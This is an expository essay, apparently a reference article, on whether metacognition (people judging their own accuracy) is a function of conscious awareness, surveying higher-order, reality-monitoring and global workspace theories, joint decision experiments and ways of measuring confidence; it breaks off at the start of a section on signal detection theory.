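# Metacognition as a Possible Function of Conscious Awareness

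## What would it mean for metacognition to be the function of consciousness?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own mental states and performance. One hypothesis in psychology and the philosophy of mind is that conscious awareness exists, at least in part, to make metacognition possible or to improve it. An eye test illustrates the capacity. A woman reading a letter chart names the large E at the top and has no doubt about it. Near the bottom she says "F?" and adds that she is only guessing. Both answers are correct, but she could tell that she was correct only about the E.

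"That is an E" is a first-order judgement, a judgement about the world. "I'm sure of that one" is a second-order judgement, because it concerns the woman's own first-order judgement. When she expresses it in a form others can use, she gives a confidence report. Laboratories collect such reports with rating scales, buttons and bets. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, also describes a method in which people compare two of their own decisions and pick the one they feel surer of. Fleming uses "confidence" for a person's belief that her own judgement or action will succeed, and "certainty" for beliefs about everything else. This distinction helps with the F, where the woman is very uncertain what the smudge is but quite clear that her answer was a guess.

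A person has high metacognitive sensitivity if she tends to be sure when she is right and hesitant when she is wrong. She has a metacognitive bias if she rates nearly everything as certain, or nearly everything as a guess. The two are separate, so a timid person and a bold one can be equally good at telling their correct answers from their mistakes.

All of this belongs to the monitoring side of metacognition. The control side is what she does with the result, such as squinting, asking to see the line again, or telling the optician that the other lens was better. Koriat, in *Metacognition and Consciousness*, takes the usual framework from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 divided mental processes into an object level and a meta level. Reading and remembering happen at the object level. The meta level monitors these processes and sends back signals that regulate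 them, but the object level has no access to the meta level. A student is monitoring when he notices that a chapter hasn't sunk in, and exercising control when he therefore reads it again. Koriat admits that the boundary between the levels is not sharp, since the same operation can occur at either.

Koriat (2000) connects metacognition with consciousness because being conscious of something seems to involve knowing that one knows it. Most researchers on metacognition also assume that feelings, such as the sense that a forgotten name is still in memory, cause what people do next. *The feeling of knowing* (Koriat, 2000) proposes that automatic processes the person doesn't notice produce this feeling, which then links them to deliberate, controlled thinking. But Koriat also accepts that monitoring and control can be unconscious, and researchers disagree about what counts as metacognition. *Metacognition*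 (Proust, 2025) describes one camp that requires an explicit judgement about one's own uncertainty and another that also counts mere feelings of uncertainty, of the kind an infant might have. The broader usage is more convenient here because it leaves open whether metacognition needs awareness.

### Which consciousness?

The word "conscious" can describe a person who is awake rather than asleep or anaesthetised, or it can describe a particular mental state, such as her seeing the letter E. Being awake is clearly useful, but Rosenthal (2008) points out in *Consciousness and its function* that this does not settle whether conscious states are useful, because a person who is wide awake has plenty of thoughts, desires and perceptions that are not conscious. The metacognition hypothesis is mainly about states. A heavily sedated patient's misjudgements of her own answers are therefore poor evidence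 for it, because sedation changes a great deal besides whether she consciously sees one letter.

The standard everyday example of unconscious perception is the driver who "comes to" after several miles with no sense of having seen the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* also discusses blindsight, which has been studied much more. After damage to the primary visual cortex, some people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when they have to guess whether an X or an O appeared there, they do far better than chance, reaching 90% correct in some tasks. Most researchers consider this perception without awareness, though some think a degraded kind of awareness remains.

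In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1994) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when we see red or feel pain. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives the example of a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon.

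Block also imagines the reverse, a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt his own guesses, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind field pops into his head. He can reason from this knowledge and talk about it, but he says that he doesn't see the X and just knows it is there. Such patients don't seem to exist, but the case is useful because the super-blindsighter could be extremely confident, and right to be, without any visual experience of the X.

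Block distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness to expose a flaw in an argument about blindsight. The argument is that because blindsight patients are not conscious of the X and cannot put information about it to rational use, the function of consciousness is to put information to rational use. But the patients lack both kinds of consciousness, and access consciousness is by definition the availability of information for such use. Showing that phenomenal consciousness has this function takes further evidence. An argument about metacognition can have the same flaw. If a patient cannot tell his good guesses from his bad ones, he lacks both experience of the X and access to the information that it was an X, and either lack might explain the failure. Block allows that the missing experience may cause the missing access. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the patient's failure alone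 doesn't establish it.

### What "function" can mean

Claims about what consciousness is for are hard to compare. Niikawa, Miyahara and colleagues (2022), in *Functions of consciousness*, propose sorting them by the kind of consciousness they concern, by whether consciousness explains the function or the function explains consciousness, and by whether the link is one of necessity or sufficiency.

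Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, think researchers have focused too much on what consciousness is necessary for. They start instead from a capacity, here judging one's own accuracy, and ask what awareness contributes to it. Awareness might enable the capacity, so that people couldn't judge their accuracy at all without it. It might enhance a capacity that already works, as seeing someone's face makes it quicker to tell what they feel. It might even inhibit it, as talking interferes with holding words in memory. On this view, showing that people can do something unconsciously doesn't show that consciousness plays no part when they do it normally. Consciousness could also be necessary without having an interesting function, just as a car may need a working starter to reach 180 mph even though the engine and aerodynamics explain the speed.

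All of those are contributions that awareness makes now, but what a trait does today can differ from its evolutionary function, which is what it spread for. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, give the example of feathers. Dinosaurs had feathers before anything flew with them, and ostriches still have them though their ancestors lost the ability to fly. If awareness turned out to sharpen people's confidence judgements, that would be a present-day role. Experiments on living adults can't by themselves settle whether natural selection favoured awareness for that reason.

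Consciousness may also have no single function. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, argues that if there are several kinds of consciousness, each may have its own functions. Shepherd and Bayne make a similar point about conscious vision, pain and thought. Much of the research on confidence uses faint or brief visual patterns, so it would be rash to base a theory of pain on the results.

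We also need to ask which benefits of a conscious perception come from its being conscious. The woman's perception of the E lets her name the letter, and it might let her read a road sign. But much of that comes from the perception's content, the fact that it represents an E, and blindsight suggests that a perception can have content and influence behaviour without being conscious. Rosenthal, who doubts that being conscious adds any significant function to thoughts and desires, insists that we credit consciousness only with what a state gains by being conscious, beyond what its content already does. In an example that bears directly on metacognition, he considers the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's proposal that conscious perception makes it possible to detect errors after the event. Rosenthal replies that people can register a change in a scene without consciously perceiving it, so perhaps they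 can detect their errors that way too. Noticing a change in a scene is not the same as noticing one's own mistake, so his reply only raises a possibility. Still, supporting Gray's proposal would require comparing conscious and unconscious perceptions with the same content.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Metacognition is the function of consciousness" can mean at least four things. Each requires different evidence, and a person could accept some and reject the others.

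The *requirement claim* is that metacognition requires awareness. In the strict sense used in *Consciousness doesn't do that* (Michel, 2026), this means that an organism could not perform the function without conscious mental states. A single clean counterexample would refute the claim. If people sincerely and correctly denied seeing anything, but bet more on their correct guesses than on their wrong ones, they would be monitoring their accuracy without awareness of what they were judging.

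How much that result would refute depends on what the person has to be aware of. Shepherd and Bayne note that the question "can X be done unconsciously?" may be about an unconscious creature, a creature that doesn't know it is doing X, or a creature unaware of the stimulus. Someone could consciously feel doubt about a letter that she never consciously saw. Her case would count against the view that metacognition requires awareness of the letter, but not against the view that it requires a conscious feeling of some sort.

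The weaker *improvement claim* is that awareness makes metacognition better, whether or not metacognition is possible without it. To test it, researchers need to compare aware with unaware perception and see whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better in the aware condition. But the usual ways of abolishing awareness, such as showing a faint image followed immediately by a high-contrast pattern, also badly degrade the visual signal. The two conditions then differ in signal strength, meaning how well the person can discriminate the stimulus, whatever its physical intensity. Michel, in an exchange beneath the blog post by Schwitzgebel (2026), *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, compares this method to studying what conscious vision does by having people close their eyes. Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau therefore want researchers to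 match performance, by comparing conditions in which people get equally many answers right but differ in awareness.

Schwitzgebel is not convinced that matching performance is always a fair test. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, so height can change without bone length changing. It would still be a mistake to hold bone length fixed when studying whether height helps at basketball, because bone length makes up most of height. Discrimination might be a component of consciousness in the same way. Under global workspace theory, a content is conscious when it becomes available to many mental processes at once, and the processes that make discriminations could be among them. Matching performance would then remove part of what is being studied. Michel answers that discrimination and consciousness diverge far more than height and bone length do, with cases ranging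 from very weak performance with consciousness to very strong performance without it. Michel adds that some differences remain even when performance is matched, such as how people bet on their answers.

Overcontrol of the kind Schwitzgebel describes mostly hides real effects, so a difference in metacognition that persists at matched performance is good evidence for the improvement claim. If metacognitive sensitivity were the same with and without awareness, again at matched performance, that would count against the claim, though a defender of global workspace theory could fairly reply that the matching had removed some of the benefit.

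The *constitution claim* is that awareness consists in a kind of metacognition. This is the central idea of higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. On this view the woman consciously sees the E because her mind represents her as seeing it. Asking whether awareness *helps* with that kind of metacognition is then a little like asking whether long leg bones help a person to have long legs. The remaining question is what good it does to represent one's own states. Not every judgement about one's own mind makes a state conscious, so it also matters which kind of metacognition the theorist has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a patient who works out with a psychiatrist that he has an unconscious desire to kill his boss. His belief about the desire is correct, but the desire may still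 lack the feel of a conscious one.

The constitution claim would be false if someone were aware of a letter while nothing in her mind represented her as seeing it, or if someone had the right sort of representation but no experience. Nobody can observe either case directly, so the nearest practical test is to look for brain damage that ruins people's judgements about their own accuracy but leaves their experience intact. Such a case would refute the view that awareness consists in judging one's accuracy, but not a higher-order theory that requires the mind only to represent that it sees the letter, without estimating how likely that is to be correct.

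The *measurement claim* is that confidence reports are a good measure of awareness. This is a claim about method, so it could be true even if awareness did nothing for metacognition, much as fever can be a reliable sign of infection whatever its function. The claim is attractive because experimenters can score a confidence rating against the person's accuracy, which is harder to do with a description of an experience. Shepherd and Bayne count the rigorous use of confidence among the best methods available. Any condition in which people's confidence changes but their descriptions of what they see don't, or the reverse, would count against the claim. Block's super-blindsighter is an imaginary case of this kind.

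There are also grounds for caution, because confidence depends on things other than experience. Proust describes how people who reason in a hurry take the ease of an answer as a sign that it is correct. Proust also reports that in two-choice questions, people's confidence in an answer predicts how many others will choose it, even when the answer is wrong.

The measurement claim can also undermine tests of the requirement claim. If an experimenter counts a perception as unconscious only when the person's confidence fails to distinguish correct answers from errors, then metacognition without awareness is impossible by definition, and the experiment cannot find a counterexample. Testing the requirement claim takes some other sign of awareness, such as people's reports of what they saw.

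## Why do some theories expect the link and others reject it?

Someone who thinks awareness consists in a kind of metacognition (the constitution claim) might naturally conclude that awareness has whatever uses metacognition has. Rosenthal accepts a version of the constitution claim but rejects this conclusion, at least for thoughts, desires and intentions.

### Higher-order thoughts that add very little

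Like other higher-order theorists, Rosenthal holds that people are aware of being in their conscious states. He attributes this awareness to a separate thought about the state. For example, a man's wish for coffee is conscious when he also has a thought that he wants coffee. He rarely notices this higher-order thought, because noticing it would take yet another thought about it.

Without the higher-order thought, a wish for tea would still have the same content and still move someone towards the kettle. Any function of the wish's being conscious must therefore come from what the higher-order thought adds. Rosenthal considers the functions usually proposed for consciousness and finds that the higher-order thought adds almost nothing to them.

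One candidate function of consciousness is rational thinking. If a woman believes it's raining and wants to stay dry, it is rational for her to take an umbrella because of how the contents of her belief and desire fit together. Unconscious beliefs and desires have contents too. Rosenthal argues that they couldn't play their part in the mind unless they caused one another in ways that roughly follow those contents, so becoming conscious shouldn't make them much more rational. He also cites research by Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which consumers made better complex choices when they had not deliberated consciously, though conscious deliberation worked better for simple choices. These findings are weak support for a claim about reasoning in general, but his argument from content doesn't depend on them.

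For intentional action, Rosenthal relies on the timing experiments of Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard. Participants chose when to make a simple movement and reported when they had decided. The brain activity that led to the movement began well before the reported time of the decision. Rosenthal takes this activity to be the decision itself, which starts to produce the movement before it becomes conscious. He thinks the same may be true of other thoughts but admits that this would be harder to test.

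Rosenthal's treatment of mistakes bears most directly on metacognition. Edmund Rolls, who holds a similar theory, proposed that a person whose long chain of reasoning has gone wrong needs higher-order thoughts about the steps to find the faulty one. Rosenthal replies that a faulty step will usually clash with something else the person believes, which is enough to locate it. A diner whose total for the bill is lower than the price of the wine knows that something is wrong without thinking about his own thinking. Rosenthal adds that even if the mind contains higher-order monitors, a monitor might register only that two beliefs conflict, without representing that the person holds either of them. On his theory, that wouldn't make the beliefs conscious, so a mind could do a good deal of metacognition without any of it producing awareness.

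He accepts that people do arithmetic better when they work through the rules consciously, but he attributes this to our learning such rules in words. On his account, putting a thought into words makes the reasoning more efficient and, in humans, also makes the thought conscious, so consciousness accompanies the improvement without causing it.

Rosenthal suggests that so many of our thoughts are conscious as a by-product of language and of explaining behaviour. Early speakers might have come to explain what people said and did by supposing that they had thoughts and desires. They would have applied this theory to themselves as well, inferring their own thoughts from their own behaviour. With practice the inference would have become automatic, until people seemed to know their thoughts directly, and at that point the thoughts were conscious. The social benefits of understanding minds existed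 before this last step. Rosenthal concedes that direct awareness might come faster and more often than inference from behaviour, but he denies that this gives it a further function. A critic could object that knowing one's own mind sooner and more often sounds like an advantage, and Rosenthal does little to show that it is too small to matter.

An early objection to theories like Rosenthal's was that consciousness obviously has a function, so a theory that gives it none must be wrong. Rosenthal replies that if independent arguments show that the consciousness of thoughts does little, they support a theory that predicts this. But most of the independent arguments show only that unconscious processes *can* do a job. As Shepherd and Bayne pointed out, awareness may still contribute to the job when people do it normally.

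Rosenthal accepts that the consciousness of thoughts has effects, but he thinks they are too slight and varied to bring a steady benefit. He leaves perception out of his argument, including the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz's proposal that people can think flexibly about what they perceive only if they perceive it consciously. Rosenthal is committed to the constitution claim, in the sense that awareness consists in representing one's own states. His view of error correction counts against the requirement claim, and he doubts the improvement claim for reasoning. He leaves open whether awareness improves perceptual judgments, such as a woman's judgment of whether she read a letter correctly.

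### Telling the world from noise and imagination

Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring is also a higher-order theory, but one in which the higher-order state has a function in perception. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* introduces this function by describing how activity in visual areas can be misleading. Neurons that normally respond to faces also fire at random, sometimes as strongly as when a face is present, and activity in visual areas can carry information about an object that a person is only remembering or expecting to see. Someone who believed everything this activity indicated would believe in many things that weren't there.

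Imagination makes the problem worse, and Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* why the brain can't easily avoid it. A person who wonders whether a couch will fit through the front door can imagine turning it around. This requires knowledge of how objects look and move. The brain could hold a complete second copy of that knowledge for use in imagination, but this would be very wasteful. Copying just the image of the couch wouldn't help, because the image doesn't contain the knowledge needed to turn it. It is more efficient to imagine with the perceptual system itself, and recordings of brain activity indicate that people do. But the brain then needs a way to keep track of whether activity in that system comes from seeing a couch or imagining one.

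In Lau's theory, a mechanism called the discriminator receives signals from perceptual areas if they are strong enough and last long enough. It combines several cues to classify each signal as perception, imagination or noise. The most important cue is probably how far the activity rises above the usual level of noise. Another is whether the signal changes with the person's intentions, which suggests that the person is producing it. No single cue is decisive. For example, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea point out that images sometimes come to mind unbidden, and that people also exert control over real perception when they pay attention to something.

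The discriminator outputs a pointer, which in computing is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. It also classifies the signal at that address, roughly as reflecting the world right now or as generated internally. Suppose it classifies a signal for a red dot as reflecting the world. The systems that form beliefs receive the pointer and look up what it refers to, and the person then has a strong tendency to believe that there is a red dot in front of him, even if he knows for other reasons that there isn't one. According to the theory, he is conscious of the dot when the discriminator sends this pointer to the belief system. If it sends none, his brain may still process the dot, but he doesn't consciously see it.

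Some evidence for this comes from images that researchers hold still on the retina, for example with a tiny projector on a contact lens. Real objects don't usually follow a person's eye movements, so a reality monitor ought to classify such an image as internal, and the images do fade from view. Visual adaptation, the decline in response to an unchanging stimulus, might also explain the fading, though a review that Michel cites concluded that adaptation isn't enough. Michel explains blindsight in a similar way. The brain damage lowers visual activity, but the discriminator is still calibrated for the old level of noise, so it treats real signals as too weak to be reliable. The opposite error would explain why people are overconfident about what they see at the edge of their vision. Because miscalibration can explain either too little awareness or too much, these explanations need independent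 evidence of how the discriminator is calibrated.

In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, Fleming (2019) proposes a related model in which reporting awareness of something is an inference at two levels. The lower level represents what is there, such as stripes that tilt left or right. The higher level is a single state that represents only whether anything is there.

The two levels can give different answers, as one of Fleming's simulations shows. The model takes two readings, which can be thought of as coming from a "left" detector and a "right" detector. Left-tilted stripes give average readings of 1.5 and 0.5, right-tilted stripes give 0.5 and 1.5, and a blank screen gives 0.5 on both, with random variation around these averages (a standard deviation of 1). Suppose the readings are 0.8 and 0. Their relative likelihood is 0.69 for left-tilted stripes, 0.31 for right-tilted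 stripes and 0.84 for a blank screen. If the two tilts are equally common, the likelihood for "something is there" is the average of 0.69 and 0.31, which is 0.50. If blank screens are as common as stripes, the probability that something is there is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.84), or about 37%, so the model would report seeing nothing. But if it had to choose a tilt, it would favour left over right by 69 to 31. With other readings, the odds might be 55 to 45 and the model might still report seeing nothing. Confidence about *what* was there can therefore change while the answer to *whether* anything was there stays no.

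Fleming's model and global workspace theory also make different predictions about what happens in the brain when someone concludes that nothing is there. In Fleming's model, a state near the top of the hierarchy represents both presence and absence, so either conclusion should engage it about equally. In global workspace theory, an absent stimulus never enters the workspace, so the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that both theories emphasise, should show little activity. Fleming cites an experiment in which Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons responded to "present" and "absent" decisions, with similar timing and strength, before the monkeys knew which movement they would have to make. This is good evidence that the brain actively represents absence as a decision, but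 weaker evidence about experience, because the monkeys had been trained to report absence.

Fleming presents the model mainly as an account of how people come to *report* awareness. He also describes a stronger reading, on which awareness and metacognitive reports depend on shared mechanisms. Only this reading comes close to the constitution claim, but Fleming thinks the higher-order state may not be sufficient for awareness even then. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) compares theories of this family by how much the higher-order state represents. In Fleming's model, it represents only the strength of the signal. In Lau's theory, it also represents whether the signal is real or imagined. In a theory by the philosopher Richard Brown, it represents the content as well, so a higher-order state about a red dot is itself partly about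 red.

Reality monitoring counts as metacognition because it evaluates the person's own perceptual states, but it is very different from a confidence report. It runs automatically and unprompted, and it produces a tendency to believe something about the world, whereas a confidence report expresses a view about one's own answer. A person's considered view can also conflict with this tendency, as in a lucid dream, where everything feels real but the dreamer knows he is dreaming.

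Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people's confidence reflects errors in their reality monitoring. Participants looked for faint striped patterns in visual noise. In some blocks they imagined the pattern they were looking for, in others one at right angles to it, and in others nothing. After each trial they reported whether a pattern had been there and moved a slider between "complete guess" and "absolutely certain". Imagining the same pattern made people more likely to report one, but no better at telling when it was there. Their confidence shifted along with their answers, rather than dropping for those reports as it should have if they had realised what was happening. This result held in a group of 102 people and again in a group of 111. When asked at the end of the experiment, participants showed some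 insight into the effect of imagining, but those with more insight were no better at allowing for the effect from trial to trial.

So errors in reality monitoring seem to carry over to confidence. The experiment alone doesn't show that the two are separate processes, since a single process behind both would also make them change together. Michel speculates that the brain reuses some of the discriminator's computations when a person judges how likely an answer is to be right. If so, confidence judgments shouldn't be able to use signals that never reach the discriminator, and people should be poor at judging the accuracy of their unconscious perceptions. This commits Michel to the requirement claim for explicit confidence, as well as the constitution claim for reality monitoring. Neither claim implies that the purpose of consciousness is to produce confidence reports. In Lau's theory, the role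 of consciousness is to connect perception with belief, and Fleming and Michel have since linked reality monitoring with planning.

### Global availability and self-monitoring

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, argue that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of processing in the brain. Their example is a driver who suddenly notices that the fuel light is on. The information is now available for many purposes, so she can remember it, talk about it and look for a petrol station. They call this global availability, or C1, and it is what global workspace theory describes. She may also know that she has seen the light, or realise that she misread the gauge a moment ago. They call this self-monitoring, or C2, and equate it with metacognition. Much of the brain's processing, including recognising faces and extracting the meaning of words,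 involves neither, and they label it C0.

They describe C1 and C2 as "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that either can occur without the other. C1 occurs without C2 when a person can report something but has poor insight into how accurate she is. C2 occurs without C1 when some process monitors her performance but she can't report that it is doing so.

They also give C1, or global availability, a function of its own. A thirsty elephant can walk straight to a water hole as much as 50 kilometres away. It has to combine what it sees, smells and remembers, choose one destination and stick to it for a long time, while coordinating everything else it does with that goal. They hypothesise that global availability evolved to bring information together in this way, which specialised processes working in parallel cannot do. Their explanation does not involve self-monitoring.

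If "awareness" means global availability, this position contradicts both the requirement claim and the constitution claim, because self-monitoring could occur without awareness and awareness wouldn't consist in it. Confidence would also be an unreliable measure of awareness, because a person could have the content fully available and still misjudge her accuracy. If "awareness" means self-monitoring, the constitution claim is true, but only by definition. Under that definition, a brain process that detects a slip the person never notices would count as conscious, although most people would call it a standard example of something unconscious.

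Lau, one of the three authors, leaves less room for such a split in his theory of perceptual reality monitoring, which holds that a content isn't conscious unless the discriminator classifies it as real. But the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because classifying a signal as real is different from having accurate confidence. A person could see a letter vividly and still misjudge how often she reads such letters correctly.

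### Why combining information calls for confidence

Shea and Frith (2019), in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, accept the distinction between global availability and metacognition but argue that the first never occurs without the second, because every content in the global workspace comes with some estimate of its reliability. They base this on the workspace's function. It brings together contents from sight, memory, emotion and the control of movement so that the person can reason with them, and reasoning well with several sources means giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

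Suppose a man wants to know whether a bookcase 82 cm wide will fit into an alcove. By eye, the alcove looks 80 cm wide. He also remembers measuring it once, and the figure he remembers is 86 cm. His judgements by eye are typically off by about 2 cm, and his memory for such figures by about 4 cm. (These are standard deviations, and the example assumes that the two errors are independent and that neither source is systematically too high or too low.) The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. That gives 1/4 = 0.25 for his eyes and 1/16 = 0.0625 for his memory. Each weight is the precision of that source divided by the total, so his eyes get 0.8 and his memory gets 0.2. The combined estimate is

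0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 86 = 81.2 cm,

and he should leave the bookcase in the shop. A plain average of the two figures would have been 83 cm, and he would have bought it.

The weighted estimate is typically off by about 1.8 cm, slightly less than if he used his eyes alone. The plain average is typically off by about 2.2 cm, so he would do better to ignore his poor memory than to give it equal weight. To work out the weights, he needs the reliabilities of both estimates in the workspace, as well as the figures 80 and 86.

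The brain already does something like this automatically when it combines vision with touch, and Shea and Frith expect the workspace to rely on the same principle. They extend it to more complex decisions. For example, a woman considers buying a chocolate bar for her nephew. She knows he likes them but remembers that he is allergic to nuts. She isn't sure whether this bar is free of nuts, but she is very sure she would regret it if he fell ill, so she doesn't buy it. A measure of confidence that applies to facts, memories and feelings alike lets her weigh them against one another.

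Shea and Frith's theory involves less metacognition than Rosenthal's. They compare two sentences about an imaginary John. One says that he is uncertain, and the other says that he is sure that Tehran is the capital of Iran. Only the second repeats what John believes. In Rosenthal's theory, a conscious state needs a higher-order thought that repeats its content in this way. For Shea and Frith, it is enough that the content carries some indication of how much to trust it.

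Shea and Frith think reasoning without such marks of confidence would be worse, not impossible. This weakens their argument, because people often reason badly. If an efficient workspace would contain confidence, we have a reason to look for it there, but experiments have to show that it is present. They cite several. When people had to manipulate items in working memory during an unrelated visual task, their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy, but merely holding items in memory didn't have this effect. We should expect this if confidence and conscious reasoning share the same limited workspace. An electrical signal also appears over the front of the scalp about a tenth of a second after a person makes a mistake, even when nobody has asked about confidence, provided that the person consciously saw the stimulus.

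They argue, against Dehaene and colleagues, that poor insight still counts as insight. People often misjudge their memories because they take the ease of remembering as a sign of accuracy, but the memory still comes with a degree of confidence, even if that confidence is wrong. This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a defender can always describe poor insight as inaccurate confidence. The strongest counterevidence would be a mental content that people could freely report and reason with, but to which they gave the same weight however unreliable it was.

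None of the four claims quite describes this position. Shea and Frith hold the converse of the requirement claim, that awareness always brings metacognition, and accept that metacognition occurs unconsciously as well. They also reverse the order of explanation, arguing that metacognition serves consciousness because confidence helps conscious contents perform their function. Their view lends some support to the measurement claim, since every conscious content should come with a confidence value that a person could report, though that value would often be inaccurate.

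### Telling other people how sure we are

If unconscious processes can already weigh signals by their reliability, it is puzzling that we can also think and say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". Shea, Boldt, Frith and three colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, propose that the function of explicit confidence is to coordinate several people.

Shea and colleagues use the familiar distinction between system 1, which is fast, automatic and needs no working memory, and system 2, which is slow, relies on working memory and is typically conscious. System 1 can include simple metacognition. When many neurons represent the length of a line, the spread in their responses carries information about how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses this spread to set how much influence the estimate has, Shea and colleagues count that as metacognition, whether or not the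 person is aware of it. Their behavioural examples include skilled typists who slow down after errors they don't know they have made.

A brain can learn automatically which of its own signals to trust, but this kind of learning can't compare signals between people. When two hunters are after a rabbit, neither one's brain has access to the spread of responses in the other's, so the first has to tell the second that he has a clear view. On this account, system 2 selects some of the information about reliability, puts it in a form that people can communicate, and determines how to respond when someone else reports being sure or unsure. People can then also teach one another strategies, such as thinking of farm animals and then pets when they run out of animal names.

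The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two people sat in a dark room, each viewing the same images on a separate screen. On every trial they saw two displays in succession, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately pressed a button to indicate which display contained the odd patch. If they agreed, the next trial began; otherwise, they talked for as long as they liked and settled on a joint answer.

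The researchers varied the contrast of the odd patch and plotted how often people chose each display against that contrast. A steeper curve means that the person or pair is more sensitive. In *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, Frith reports that the pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better member. The pairs therefore did more than learn to follow that member.

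To explain the gain, the researchers assumed that partners tell each other how strong the evidence seems relative to their own noise, and that the pair goes with the stronger side. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the pair's sensitivity as (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 should reach about 1.41 together. If one has 1 and the other 0.5, they should reach 1.06, which is barely better than the stronger partner alone. With 1 and 0.3 they should reach 0.92, which is worse than the stronger partner alone. The pair should match its stronger partner when the weaker one is about 41% as sensitive.

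The loss has the same cause as the man's mistake with the alcove. "Fairly sure" from a poor observer means the evidence is strong relative to that observer's noisy vision. If the pair gives it the same weight as "fairly sure" from a good observer, the poor observer has too much influence. Partners who shared both their estimates and their noise levels could weight the estimates properly and would never do worse than their better member. *Does interaction matter?* fits this account. Taking the more confident partner's answer was as accurate as discussion when the two were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't. People who could talk took account of how believable their partner's confidence was.

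Confidence can also mislead a pair. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which partners kept relying on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer, and did worse together than alone. This supports the idea that partners use confidence, but shows that the benefit of working together depends on people having decent insight into their own accuracy.

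The experiments therefore give good support to the modest version of the proposal, that explicit confidence helps people work together. Shea and colleagues distinguish it from two bolder versions. The first is that the ability to represent confidence explicitly *evolved* for cooperation, and that using it to manage one's own thinking came later as a side effect. The second is that system 2 as a whole evolved for cooperation. The finding that adults do better by talking is little evidence for or against either, and it does not show that the shared confidence has to be conscious. *Haptic communication* also provides evidence that partners who interact through touch can share confidence implicitly.

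Shea and colleagues reject the requirement claim for metacognition in general but accept something like it for metacognition that people put into words. By "conscious" they mean access consciousness. Information that a person can tell others is conscious in that sense almost by definition, so their proposal is about why certain information becomes available and does not explain phenomenal experience.

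These theories predict that, in an unfamiliar joint task, preventing partners from telling each other how sure they are will harm performance in a way that preventing them from describing what they saw does not. Loading their working memory should do similar harm by making the confidence they communicate less accurate. The evolutionary versions can also be tested across cultures. If explicit metacognition is mostly genetic, it should vary little between societies, and children should develop it early and without instruction. If it varies a great deal and depends on teaching, people may have learned from one another how to know when they are sure.

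## How do researchers measure how well people judge their own accuracy?

To test these theories, researchers need to measure how closely a person's confidence follows her accuracy. They ask her to make a first-order judgement with a known right answer, such as whether a faint pattern of stripes tilts left or right, and to report her confidence on each trial. After a hundred trials or more, they compare her confidence after right answers with her confidence after errors.

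### Ways of asking

Researchers most often ask people to rate their confidence, for example from 1 ("guessing") to 4 ("certain"). Some ask for the answer and the confidence together, on one scale from "sure it was left" to "sure it was right". Ratings are quick to collect, but one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. Asking for a percentage helps because researchers can check whether people who say "70%" are right 70% of the time.

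Researchers can ask a person to wager money or points on her answer instead of rating her confidence with a number. She wins or loses the stake depending on whether she was right. This gives her a reason to take the question seriously, and she doesn't have to interpret the word "confidence". But how much she bets also depends on how much she minds losing.

Researchers can also ask people to compare two of their own decisions and choose the one they are more confident in, as in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*. Someone with low confidence in every decision still has to choose one, so her general level of confidence has little effect on the result. For the same reason, this method doesn't measure how confident she is overall.

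Finally, the experimenter can let people decline a trial, usually for a small but certain reward. If they tend to decline when they would have been wrong, they should do better on the trials they accept than on similar trials where they had to answer. Declining requires no words, but it is harder to interpret. People could learn to skip faint pictures just as they learn to press the left button for left-tilted ones, without considering their own accuracy. The experimenter also doesn't learn how they would have answered the trials they skipped.

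All these methods concern one decision at a time. People also hold settled beliefs about their abilities, such as "I have a bad memory", and evaluate emotional states that have no obvious right answer. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) warn that the recent focus on momentary confidence has made research more precise but risks neglecting these other parts of metacognition. Momentary confidence is still the part that matters most for the question of whether awareness helps people know when they are right.

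### Signal detection theory

Before measuring how well people judge their own accuracy, researchers need to know how well they do the task. The percentage of correct answers is an imperfect guide because it depends on people's habits of answering as well as their eyesight. For example, if the task is to say which way stripes tilt, someone who answers "right" unless the stripes very clearly tilt left will get nearly all the right-tilted patterns correct and many of the left-tilted ones wrong.

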